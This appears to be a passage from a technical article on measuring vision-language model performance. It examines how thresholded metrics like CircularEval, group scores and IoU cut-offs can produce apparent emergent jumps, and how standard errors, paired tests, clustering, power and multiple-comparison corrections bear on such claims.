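If a bar's true value is 200, an answer of 210 gets full marks and 211 gets none. A model whose typical misreading shrinks from 8% to 4% would go from failing most such questions to passing most of them. This scoring rule is still in use. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) applies it to three chart benchmarks.

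The same 5% tolerance is far too generous for years. A loose rule can hide a difference between two models as easily as a strict one can exaggerate it. *EvoChart* (2024) gives the example of 1995 being accepted when the answer is 2008, and even 1908 would be accepted. *ChartQAPro* (2025) therefore requires an exact match for years and keeps the 5% margin for other numbers.

Grounding tests ask a model to draw a box around an object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

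IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area they cover together

A common rule counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. A box of exactly the right size that sits too far left by 40% of its width has an IoU of 0.43 and counts as wrong, while one that is off by 30% has an IoU of 0.54 and counts as right. *RefChartQA* (2025), which asks models to mark the parts of a chart that support their answer, has a stricter measure that gives credit only if every box for a question is right. The chance of getting credit for a question with several boxes is then also something like p^k.

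Scoring each question against a cut-off produces a jump in the average only if many questions pass the cut-off at about the same model size. Because questions differ in difficulty, models pass the cut-off on some at smaller sizes than on others, and the benchmark score can rise quite smoothly. A jump is most likely when the questions resemble each other, as four-digit additions do, and less likely on a broad benchmark with charts, maps and photographs.

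### Metrics that require several right answers

Some benchmarks ask several linked questions and give credit only if the model gets all of them right. *MME* (2023) has two yes-or-no questions for each image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". It reports ordinary accuracy and "accuracy+", and adds them together:

accuracy+ = images with both answers right / all images

subtask score = accuracy + accuracy+

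Random guessing gets 50% accuracy and 25% accuracy+. If a model's chance of answering each question correctly rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the two answers are independent, the sum of the two scores rises from 75 to 171 out of 200. Pairing the questions helps detect a model that always says "yes", which gets 50% accuracy but an accuracy+ of zero.

*MMEvalPro* (2024) links three questions in the same way. The best models trail people by more than 30 points on its strict score, compared with about 8 points on the original benchmarks.

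*Winoground* (2022) gives a model two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Zhang, Cai and Lee (2024), in *Vinoground*, do the same with 500 pairs of short videos, such as a man eating before he watches TV and a man watching TV before he eats. The text score requires the right caption for both videos, and the video score requires the right video for both captions. The group score requires all four:

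group score = text score × video score (each 0 or 1 for a given pair)

Vinoground includes two LLaVA-OneVision models, each tested at the number of video frames that suited it best.

| Model | Text | Video | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 41.6% | 29.4% | 14.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 48.4% | 35.2% | 21.8% |
| Chance level listed in the paper | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

The chance level of one in six is wrong for models like LLaVA-OneVision. Measured against it, the 7B model is below chance on the group score and the 72B model is above it, which is the pattern that the 2022 definition describes. Zhang and colleagues single out the 72B as the only open model to beat chance. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) also gives one in six for the original test, but that figure applies to CLIP-style models. These give a similarity score to each of the four pairings of caption and image,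 and both correct pairings have to score higher than both wrong ones, which happens one time in six if the scores are random. LLaVA-OneVision instead makes four separate choices between A and B, so guessing gets all four right one time in sixteen, or 6.25%.

The other results in the table support the lower figure. Several weak models with text and video scores around 25% have group scores of about 4% to 7%. Measured against 6.25%, both LLaVA-OneVision models are clearly above chance, and the apparent threshold between 7B and 72B disappears. All three scores rise by similar amounts from 7B to 72B, between 5.8 and 7.2 points.

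### CircularEval and correlated answers

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *MMBench*, a broad multiple-choice test of VLMs, introduced a scoring method called CircularEval. The program asks a question with N options N times, moving every option along by one place each time, and the model has to be right on every pass:

score = 1 if all N answers are right, otherwise 0

With four options and independent passes, a per-pass success rate of 0.5 becomes a score of 6%, and 0.9 becomes 66%. *MangaUB* (2024) has questions with up to seven options, where the same two rates would give 1% and 48%. It also uses a less strict measure, which takes the model's most frequent answer across the passes. Voting also creates a steep curve. If a majority of seven independent passes has to be right, a success rate of 0.3 gives 13% and a rate of 0.7 gives 87%.

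Real passes are not independent, since they repeat the same question about the same image. If a model that answers a question correctly in one pass does so in every pass, CircularEval doesn't change its score, and per-pass accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9 still give 50% and 90%. Passes can also be negatively correlated. A model that always picks option A gets about a quarter of four-option questions right in a single pass and none under CircularEval. A similar bias may explain why OpenFlamingo v2, an early open VLM, fell from 36.7% in a single pass to 2.6% under CircularEval.

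For better models, the passes are strongly correlated. LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a predecessor of LLaVA-OneVision, scores 73.7% on MMBench in a single pass. If the passes were independent, it would answer about 30% of questions correctly in every pass, but it answers 62.5%. The 13B version scores 75.8% in a single pass and 67.2% across all passes. These scores fit a simpler account, in which the model reliably answers some questions correctly and guesses the rest. If the 7B model reliably answered 62.5% of questions and had a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others, it would score 71.9% in a single pass. The same calculation gives 75.4% for the 13B model. Both estimates are within two points of the actual scores.

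CircularEval therefore seems to act here mainly as a correction for guessing, and much less like raising accuracy to the fourth power. It still widens the gap between the two sizes from 2.1 points to 4.7. Part of the difference may arise because the order of the options affects the larger model less. That would be a real improvement, but not in the visual skill the question is meant to test.

*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 on MMSI, a test of spatial reasoning, and scores the results in three ways. The models' parameter counts are not public.

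| Scoring | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 31.3% | 33.1% | 41.9% |
| Average over all rotations | 29.2% | 32.2% | 41.4% |
| Right on every rotation | 9.8% | 13.8% | 26.1% |

The strict score nearly triples from the smallest model to the largest, while the one-pass score grows by a third. In every row, the larger step comes between mini and the full model, so the strict rule magnifies a difference that is also present in the other rows. Someone who saw only the bottom row could easily report a breakthrough.

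### How to rescore saved answers

Anyone who has the models' outputs can check whether a jump depends on the metric by rescoring the same outputs with a different metric, as in the GPT-3 experiment.

| Published metric | Smoother alternative | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Probability of the correct option, or Brier score | The probability of every option |
| Exact match | Edit distance | The full text of the answer |
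| ANLS | 1 − NL without the cut-off | The full text of the answer |
| 5% tolerance | Size of the error, or accuracy at several tolerances | The number before scoring |
| IoU cut-off | Average IoU | The coordinates of the box |
| Accuracy+, group score, CircularEval | Share of the separate answers that are right | Every answer, including those after a failure |
| Final answer to a problem with several steps | Share of steps that are right | The written working |

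The Brier score adds up squared errors over all the options. With p for the probability given to an option, and y equal to 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others,

Brier score = Σ (y − p)²

A perfect answer has a Brier score of 0, and worse answers score higher. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the other three 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. A larger model gives the correct option 0.36 and the others 0.33, 0.18 and 0.13. Accuracy on this question rises from 0 to 1, while the Brier score only improves from 0.68 to 0.57, which more fairly reflects the small change in the probabilities.

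Many evaluations save only the chosen letter, so getting option probabilities requires a new run. MMBench's procedure lets the program stop asking a question once the model has failed one pass, which saves money but leaves no record of how the model would have done on the remaining passes. For models that reason at length before answering, the probability of the final letter is not very informative, because the written reasoning has usually determined the answer by then. Asking the question many times and counting how often the model answers correctly is more informative.

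Giving credit for each step requires a marking scheme. The LLaVA-OneVision answer about insuring a house, which has the right formula but two wrong calculations, scores zero under exact match. With one mark for the formula and one for each calculation, it gets a third of the marks. Other weightings are also reasonable, so it is best to fix the scheme before comparing results across model sizes.

If a metric accepts answers within a tolerance, recalculating scores with different tolerances is a quick way to check whether the cut-off determines where a jump appears. *ChartAgent* (2025) recalculated the accuracy of ten systems on a chart test with several margins of error. Scores rose as the margin widened, but the system that was best at 5% stayed best throughout. The same calculation for models of different sizes would show whether a jump stays between the same two models or moves when the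 tolerance changes.

A stronger check is to predict the strict score from the success rates on its parts. If the prediction is roughly right, the jump needs no further explanation. On Vinoground, multiplying the text and video scores gives 12.2% for LLaVA-OneVision 7B and 17.0% for the 72B model. The actual group scores are somewhat higher, at 14.6% and 21.8%, as expected if success on the two parts is positively correlated. The increase between the two sizes can therefore be explained without a separate skill of matching whole groups.

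The EgoSchema jump is harder to explain in this way. Each question needs only one choice, so the score doesn't multiply probabilities across many tokens or passes. Scoring only the top option could still hide gradual progress in the 0.5B model. The models are openly available, so anyone could rerun the test and record the option probabilities. The result would be useful, but for multiple-choice questions it would be harder to interpret than the mirage argument implies.

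### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

A year after the mirage paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined the steps between a model's loss and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). They used five families of language models and twelve benchmarks, all without images.

The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer among everything it could possibly write. The next step compares this with the other options on offer:

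share of correct option = p(correct) / sum of p over all the options

Accuracy is then 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise, so it can depend on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. For example, knowing that the correct answer to a four-option question has a share of 0.4 isn't enough to tell whether the model is right. It is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has the whole remaining 0.6.

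Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues calculated how closely the score on each question correlated with the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct option's raw probability had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they used the correct option's share of the total probability across all the options, only about 40% of the questions passed that mark, and with accuracy even fewer did. The Brier score was hardly better than the share, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

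These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct answer. The probabilities of correct and incorrect options also tend to rise together as models improve, possibly because a model learns what a sensible answer looks like before it can tell which one is correct.

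*Agentic Large Language Models* sums up the mirage argument as the claim that loss and token-level probability follow a smooth, predictable law underneath the jumps. On multiple-choice tests, that describes the raw probability of the correct answer fairly well, but not the quantities that decide whether the model chooses it. Finding a smooth rise after rescoring by raw probability therefore doesn't prove that a jump in accuracy is an artefact. The larger model may have learned to reject a tempting wrong answer, which on a visual test could be the ability in question. Plotting the probability of the strongest wrong option alongside that of the correct one helps to check for this.

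### How good are the objections?

Wei replied to his critics in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric, but says that people often want an exact match. For example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit wouldn't help test whether the model can add, and any rule for giving it would be arbitrary.

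In his essay *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of an athlete who jumps a little higher every week. The athlete's chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short time. Barak agrees that many abrupt curves disappear under a gradual measure, such as the height of the jump. But many real tasks are pass or fail. A long piece of reasoning fails if one step fails, so requiring every step to be right is part of the task.

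Both are right about usefulness. If a VLM has to copy twenty figures from an invoice, its usefulness can change abruptly while its reading improves slowly. But this doesn't support the claim that the model acquired a new ability at that size. In such a case, it is useful to report the curves for both whole invoices and single figures, because the single-figure curve shows how far a smaller model still has to go.

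Another objection is that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. Wei shows several such metrics on BIG-Bench all rising sharply at the same model size. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference translation. This example is weaker evidence because BLEU's partial credit is not smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU drops steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly, and that it can give a perfect three-word answer zero because there is no run of four words to match.

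The evidence for a real jump is much stronger when the loss itself changes abruptly. In Wei's example of converting words into phonetic script, the loss has a large kink that the trend in smaller models doesn't predict. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Whether models memorised the biographies changed abruptly with model size, and the change was visible in the loss on held-out text. Du and colleagues found jumps on two exam benchmarks under the Brier score as well, although they plotted them against training loss rather than model size. Zhao and colleagues' clusters of successful and failed training runs also stay separate under a continuous loss. A thresholded metric can't fully explain these cases. However, they all come from text-only models and don't show that any given jump in a VLM is of the same kind.

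A smooth metric that researchers choose after seeing the jump also deserves suspicion. If they try enough candidates, one will probably give a gentle curve, and that metric may measure something irrelevant to the ability. Edit distance gives 2724 partial credit when the correct answer is 9724. A caption can share most of its words with the correct one and describe the opposite event, as in every Vinoground pair. Wei suggests the demanding standard that a smooth substitute becomes really valuable if scores from small models can be used to predict the exact score of a larger one. He had seen no substantial evidence of this when he wrote. A metric that fails this standard can still be useful, because it is informative to know that a small model gets three of four digits right, but its smooth curve alone is weak evidence about the ability.

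The last objection is that the abilities are still unpredictable. The computer scientist Tianshi Li, quoted in Quanta Magazine (2024), argues this because the mirage paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Barak adds that people often can't break a complex task into simpler parts until they have solved it. Even with an exact forecast of a model's loss, we might not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation could not. In Barak's work on a logic problem, the error and the loss both dropped abruptly, and gradual progress was visible only in the network's internal weights.

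This objection is the strongest. Predicting a jump with the formula p^k requires knowing how p will grow, how many parts the task has and how the mistakes are correlated. That is feasible for adding four-digit numbers but much harder for a question about a three-minute video. The mirage paper makes a good case that many jumps are less sharp than they look, but a much weaker one that anyone could have predicted them. The 2024 paper by the same lead author explains why jumps on multiple-choice tests often could not be predicted.

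## Could the jump be noise from a limited set of test questions?

A model's score would change slightly if the benchmark contained different questions of the same kind. This sampling noise is far too small to explain the largest jumps in the LLaVA-OneVision tables, but several of the smaller differences could come from it.

### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The true score is the one the model would get on the whole pool. If the model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error gives the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

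SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. Intervals built in this way contain the true score about 95 times in 100. For the gap between models A and B, the simplest formula treats the two scores as independent:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

The table applies it to three differences between LLaVA-OneVision models, in percentage points.

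| Test | Questions | Sizes | Scores | Difference | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation set | 900 | 0.5B to 7B | 31.4 to 48.8 | +17.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 to 21.9 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | 7B to 72B | 57.5 to 63.7 | +6.2 | 4.7 | −3.0 to 15.4 |
| BLINK, if on the validation set | 1,901 | 0.5B to 7B | 52.1 to 48.2 | −3.9 | 1.6 | −7.1 to −0.7 |

The MMMU gap is more than seven standard errors wide, so the choice of questions can't explain it. The interval for the MM-Vet gap includes zero, even though papers often present gaps of about that size as progress.

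*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to grade each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The formula is exact for answers marked right or wrong but, as Miller points out, overestimates the error when answers can get partial credit, so 4.7 is an upper limit. Calculating the true figure requires the score on each question.

The other qualification is that the error margins in the MM-Vet paper are incomplete. Yu and colleagues list an early LLaVA 7B model at 23.8 ± 0.6, but the 0.6 comes from grading the same answers five times. It leaves out the choice of grader and the sampling noise from having only 218 questions, which could be as much as 2.9 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) varied the grading model and the wording of its instructions in two applications, and found that the usual standard errors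 were 53–70% too small.

The BLINK result depends on which questions Li and colleagues used, and they don't say. BLINK has 3,807 questions, 1,901 for validation and 1,906 for testing. The evaluation toolkit EvalScope uses the validation set by default, and on that set the fall from 0.5B to 7B is 2.4 standard errors. On both sets together it would be 3.4. But Li and colleagues class BLINK as a multi-image test, and only 2,218 of its questions have more than one image. If they used only the multi-image questions from one set, roughly 1,100, the fall would be 1.8 standard errors and its confidence interval would include zero.

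These formulas rely on the normal distribution, which works poorly for small tests and for scores near 0 or 100%. A model that gets 0 out of 20 has a standard error of zero by the formula, as if its failure were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests for which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, intervals meant to be right 95% of the time were right 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that statistics packages include. For a model with no right answers, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

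1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

This gives 16% for 20 questions and 2% for 200. The correction matters especially for claims of emergence, because they often start from a small model that scores zero. A model that can do the task one time in seven could still score zero on a test of 20 questions.

### Two models, one set of questions

Models in one family are tested on the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, both scores go up and the gap between them hardly changes. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the two models on each question. The formula for independent scores is suited to models tested on different questions.

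Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 90 | 10 |
| Small model wrong | 26 | 74 |

The small model scores 50% and the large one 58%. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points, so the 8-point gap is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be noise.

But 164 of the questions have no bearing on which model is better, because both models got them right or both got them wrong. With b for the number that only the large model got right and c for the number that only the small one did, the paired standard error is

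SE(paired) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error of the gap here is √(36 − 16²/200) / 200, or 2.9 percentage points. The interval for the gap now runs from 2.2 to 13.8 points, which excludes zero.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the models were equally good, each of the 36 questions that separate them would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 36 tosses of a coin. The statistic is

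z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 16 / 6 ≈ 2.7

An exact calculation for the coin tosses gives a p-value of 0.011, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10, in either direction, if the models were equally good. The software library that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci* uses the exact calculation when the models differ on fewer than 25 questions and an approximation otherwise.

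The benefit of pairing depends on how much the models' successes overlap. If they were unrelated, only the large model would have answered about 58 questions correctly, and only the small one about 42. The gap would still be 8 points, but z would be 16/10, the same as without pairing.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar overall scores tend to get the same questions right. On many tests, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of a single score, or roughly 30% smaller than the unpaired standard error of the gap. By this rule of thumb, the fall on the BLINK validation set would be 3.4 standard errors instead of 2.4. The MM-Vet gap would be about 1.9 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of 1.96, and allowing for partial credit might raise it above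 that threshold.

Li and colleagues publish only total scores, so a paired test would require rerunning the models and saving the result for each question. The paper's scores come from greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs the most probable next token, so most of the noise here comes from the choice of questions. Sampling tokens at random adds noise too, as does variation between training runs.

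### Questions that share an image or video

So far, each question has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Many visual benchmarks ask several questions about one image or video, and a model that misreads the image may get all of them wrong. Questions that belong together in this way form a cluster. Miller corrects the standard error by adding a term for every pair of questions within a cluster:

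SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the model's scores on two different questions in the same cluster, and s̄ is its average score. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

With m questions in each cluster and a correlation of r between them, the correction comes to

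SE(clustered) ≈ SE × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

Miller found that the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34, on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It nearly doubled on a set of 250 maths problems translated into ten languages, but rose by only a tenth on another reading test. The size of the effect doesn't depend only on the number of questions per passage.

*WOVEN*, the study of visual world modelling, has 6,228 questions in its main test set, built from 594 sources, about ten per source. For a model that scores 26%, the standard error is 0.56 points if the questions are independent. A modest correlation of 0.1 within each source would raise it to about 0.8, and a perfect correlation would raise it to 1.8, as if the test had only 594 questions. MMVP has smaller clusters, which *VipAct* (2024) describes as 300 questions about 150 pairs of images. MM-Vet has 218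 questions on 200 images, so correcting for shared images would hardly change its standard error.

Researchers can also handle clusters by simulation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) asks each question in several paraphrases, and its method draws whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, to see how much the result varies. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tests whether visual prompts improve scores. It randomly swaps the labels "with prompt" and "without prompt", for all the questions about an image together, and checks how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. The same procedure works for two model sizes, with "7B" and "72B" as the labels.

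None of these methods helps much if there are only a few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the clustered formula also gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the intended accuracy.

### How many questions are enough?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if the gap is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when no gap exists. For two independent scores near p, the number of questions each model has to answer to detect a gap of δ is

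n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a gap of 5 points near 50%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 questions. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. The last column below uses Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons.

| Gap near 50% | Questions, unpaired | Questions, paired |
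|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,810 | 4,905 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 785 |
| 10 points | 390 | 195 |
| 20 points | 100 | 50 |

Miller advises that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. The example mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models. Its assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 730. The advice is still reasonable, since real scores are often noisier than those in the example.

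The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest gap that an existing test can reliably detect. Without pairing, this is about 4.5 points for BLINK's validation set, 6.6 for MMMU's and 13 for MM-Vet. A steady gain of 5 points from one model size to the next would usually not reach significance on MM-Vet. Any that did would be overestimated, because a measured gap on its 218 questions must be at least 9.4 points to be significant. A smooth rise can therefore appear in a paper as several sizes with "no significant difference" followed by one large jump.

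Scoring a model by the probability it gives the correct option helps to reveal gradual progress and also reduces noise. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, scoring this way instead of with 0 or 1 cuts the variance between questions from 1/4 to 1/12. For models that answer without reasoning at length first, this reduces noise as much as tripling the number of questions.

### Searching for the largest jump

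People usually find jumps by picking the most striking numbers out of a table, rather than by choosing a benchmark in advance. Suppose a larger model's true accuracy is exactly 10 points higher than a smaller one's on each of thirty tests of 218 questions each. The unpaired standard error of each gap is 4.8 points. On average, the largest of the thirty measured gaps would be about 20 points and the smallest about zero. Anyone who looked only at these extremes would report one ability that emerged and one that didn't improve with size, even though the true gap is the same on all thirty tests.

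Sampling noise is larger when a benchmark is divided into subtasks, because each has fewer questions. EvalScope lists 14 BLINK subtasks, with 117 to 172 validation questions each. With 120 questions, and without pairing the models' answers by question, the 95% interval for the gap between two models extends almost 13 points in either direction. Even if the larger model's true gain were the same on all 14 subtasks, the largest measured gain would typically be about 10 points above the average.

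*WOVEN* reports that understanding of eight physical principles emerges in a fixed order as models grow, and counts a principle as acquired once a model scores 40%. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, gravity and inertia reach that threshold at 7B, three more principles at 32B and another two at 72B. The scores suggest that each principle was tested with about 144 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points. At 7B, inertia passes with 41.0% and cohesion fails with 37.5%, a difference of five questions.

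*WOVEN* reports nearly the same order in two other families, but those models answered the same questions. If the gravity questions happened to be easy, they would be easy for every family. The agreement is also incomplete. In Google's Gemma-3 family, cohesion passes at 12B with 44.4%, while inertia is still at 33.3%. At 27B, inertia passes and cohesion drops back to 38.9%. Gravity is well ahead in most models, so part of the order may be real, but these data can't support the exact sequence.

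The simplest remedy for a long search is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. Thirty tests with two gaps each make 60 comparisons, so a p-value would have to be below 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm in the whole search under 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

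The Benjamini-Hochberg method has a different aim, which is to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k, out of m comparisons, a limit of 0.05 × k/m. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that one and all the smaller ones. With five comparisons the limits are:

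| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

One of these findings is significant under the Bonferroni correction, two under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search for abilities worth studying, where a few false positives do little harm. Bonferroni or Holm is more appropriate for a claim that a particular ability emerged.

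The number of comparisons must include every one the researchers looked at, reported or not. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine language models on MMLU, a text benchmark with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant before the correction but not after it. Chandrahas had only the total scores, and a paired test, which compares models question by question, might have found some of these three gaps significant.

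In the LLaVA-OneVision tables, the jumps on MMMU and EgoSchema easily remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 60 comparisons. The EgoSchema jump, from 26.8% to 60.1%, would be five standard errors even if the test had only 100 questions. The fall on BLINK has an unpaired p-value of 0.016 on the validation set, far above the Bonferroni limit. On the validation and test sets combined, the p-value would be 0.0007, just under the limit.

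Retesting on new questions is more convincing than correcting for multiple comparisons. A researcher who finds a jump on one set of questions can name the benchmark and the two model sizes in advance, then test the same models on another set. This is a single comparison, so it needs no correction, and luck in the first set does not affect the second. BLINK is well suited to this because its two sets are almost equal in size. MMMU has more than 10,000 questions outside its validation set.

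### Is the small model really guessing?

Under the 2022 definition, the smaller models must score at chance, which needs to be tested separately. If a random guess is right with probability g, the score from guessing on n questions has a standard error of √(g(1 − g)/n). A score more than 1.645 standard errors above g is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, which looks only for scores better than chance. When n is small, an exact binomial calculation is safer.

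LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B scores 26.8% on EgoSchema, where random guessing gets 20%. That gap would be just significant on 100 questions and clearly significant on 500. On MMMU, the same model's 31.4% is 6.7 standard errors above random guessing and 3.1 above the 26.8% from always picking the most frequent answer. The smallest model therefore already does better than guessing on both benchmarks.

A score at chance is harder to interpret, because failing to rule out guessing doesn't show that the ability is absent. On a subtask with 120 four-option questions, a model has to score about 31.5% to be significantly above chance, and a model whose true score is 30% will reach that only about one time in three. Researchers who want to claim that a model is at chance should decide beforehand how close to chance it must be, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. *A Calibrated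 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes limits in advance for the same purpose. Showing that a model is within 3 points of 25% takes at least 560 questions with the 90% interval that is standard for such tests, even if the model scores exactly 25%.

A model that scores at chance on average can also show skill on some questions and bias on others. *WOVEN* counts a model as above chance only if its p-value is below 0.0001, a limit made strict to allow for about 300 such tests. Qwen2.5-VL 3B fails this test, scoring 26.3% overall. But it scores 42.2% on questions that show a scene before and after a change and ask which action caused it, which is far too high for guessing. On questions about what a different action would have led to, it scores 17.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

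Scores below chance usually mean that something is steering the model towards wrong answers. When asked what a scene would look like after the camera moves around an object, the 3B model chose the unchanged picture in 102 of 300 cases, where guessing would give about 75. *WOVEN* finds no such preference from 7B upwards. Starting below chance makes the jump larger. On the questions about a different action, the score rises by 37 points between 3B and 7B, but the first 7 points only bring the model up to chance.

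### A significant gap is not a threshold

All these tests check whether two scores differ by more than luck would explain. If an ability grows steadily with model size, they will detect a difference between any two sizes, given enough questions. Showing a threshold requires scores from at least three sizes, because it depends on the shape of the curve.

On MMMU, LLaVA-OneVision gains 17.4 points from 0.5B to 7B and 8.0 from 7B to 72B. Both gains are significant. They amount to 14.7 and 8.2 points per tenfold increase in backbone size, so the curve seems to bend at 7B. These rates differ by 6.6 points, with an unpaired standard error of 3.8. The standard error is this large because any error in the 7B score raises one rate and lowers the other. The difference is only 1.7 standard errors, so the three scores are compatible with a straight line.

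On EgoSchema the rates differ by 26 points, which would be about five standard errors on a test of 500 questions. Sampling noise doesn't explain a bend of that size. But this comparison rules out only a straight line, and many smooth curves would bend as much across a fifteenfold difference in model size.

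## Would the jump appear again if the models were retrained or rerun?

A confidence interval over questions doesn't cover how the scores might change if the developers retrained the two models or someone ran them with a different prompt. Rerunning a VLM with the same prompt usually changes its score by less than a point, but rewording the prompt can change it by several. Retraining a small language model with the same design can change whether it has a skill at all. Nobody knows how often this happens in VLMs, because developers rarely train the same one twice.

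### What each kind of repeat measures

Retraining produces new weights, while re-evaluation keeps the weights and changes something about the test. For a VLM, the random seed usually sets the projector's initial weights and the order of the training samples. The language backbone and vision encoder come from earlier training runs that were also subject to chance, so retraining only the VLM misses part of the variation.

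| What changes | What the repeat measures |
|---|---|
| The random choice of tokens | Variation in the model's answers |
| The hardware or software | Effects of small rounding differences |
| The prompt wording or option order | Sensitivity to how the question looks |
| The grading model | Disagreement between graders |
| The seed for VLM training | Luck in the VLM's own training |
| The seed for backbone training too | Luck in learning language as well |

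Wang splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from varying answers to the same question. The same rule, the law of total variance, extends to training runs:

variance of the score = T + Q/n + A/(nK)

T is the variance between training runs, Q is the variance in success rate across questions, and A is the average variance between a model's repeated answers to the same question. The test has n questions, and the model answers each one K times.

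Only the last two terms shrink as the test grows. Suppose a model scores about 50% on 1,000 questions and gives the same answers every time it is run, but its score would vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. The questions contribute a standard error of 1.6 points, which makes the total standard error 1.9 points. With 10,000 questions, the total falls to 1.1 points, and adding more questions cannot bring it below one point.

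The balance between question noise and answer noise depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. On CRUXEval, a test about computer code, Wang found that question noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same. Averaging several answers per question therefore reduces noise most at high temperatures.

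Measuring A takes little compute. Wang shows that calculating the variance of the answers to each question and averaging the results gives a more precise estimate than running the whole test several times and measuring the spread of the total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers each, the variance of the estimate from total scores was about 500 times that of the estimate from individual questions. The question-by-question method doesn't work for T, because a training run affects all the answers together. The only evidence about T is one score per trained model, so an estimate from a few models is imprecise. With three training runs and normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to about six times the measured value.

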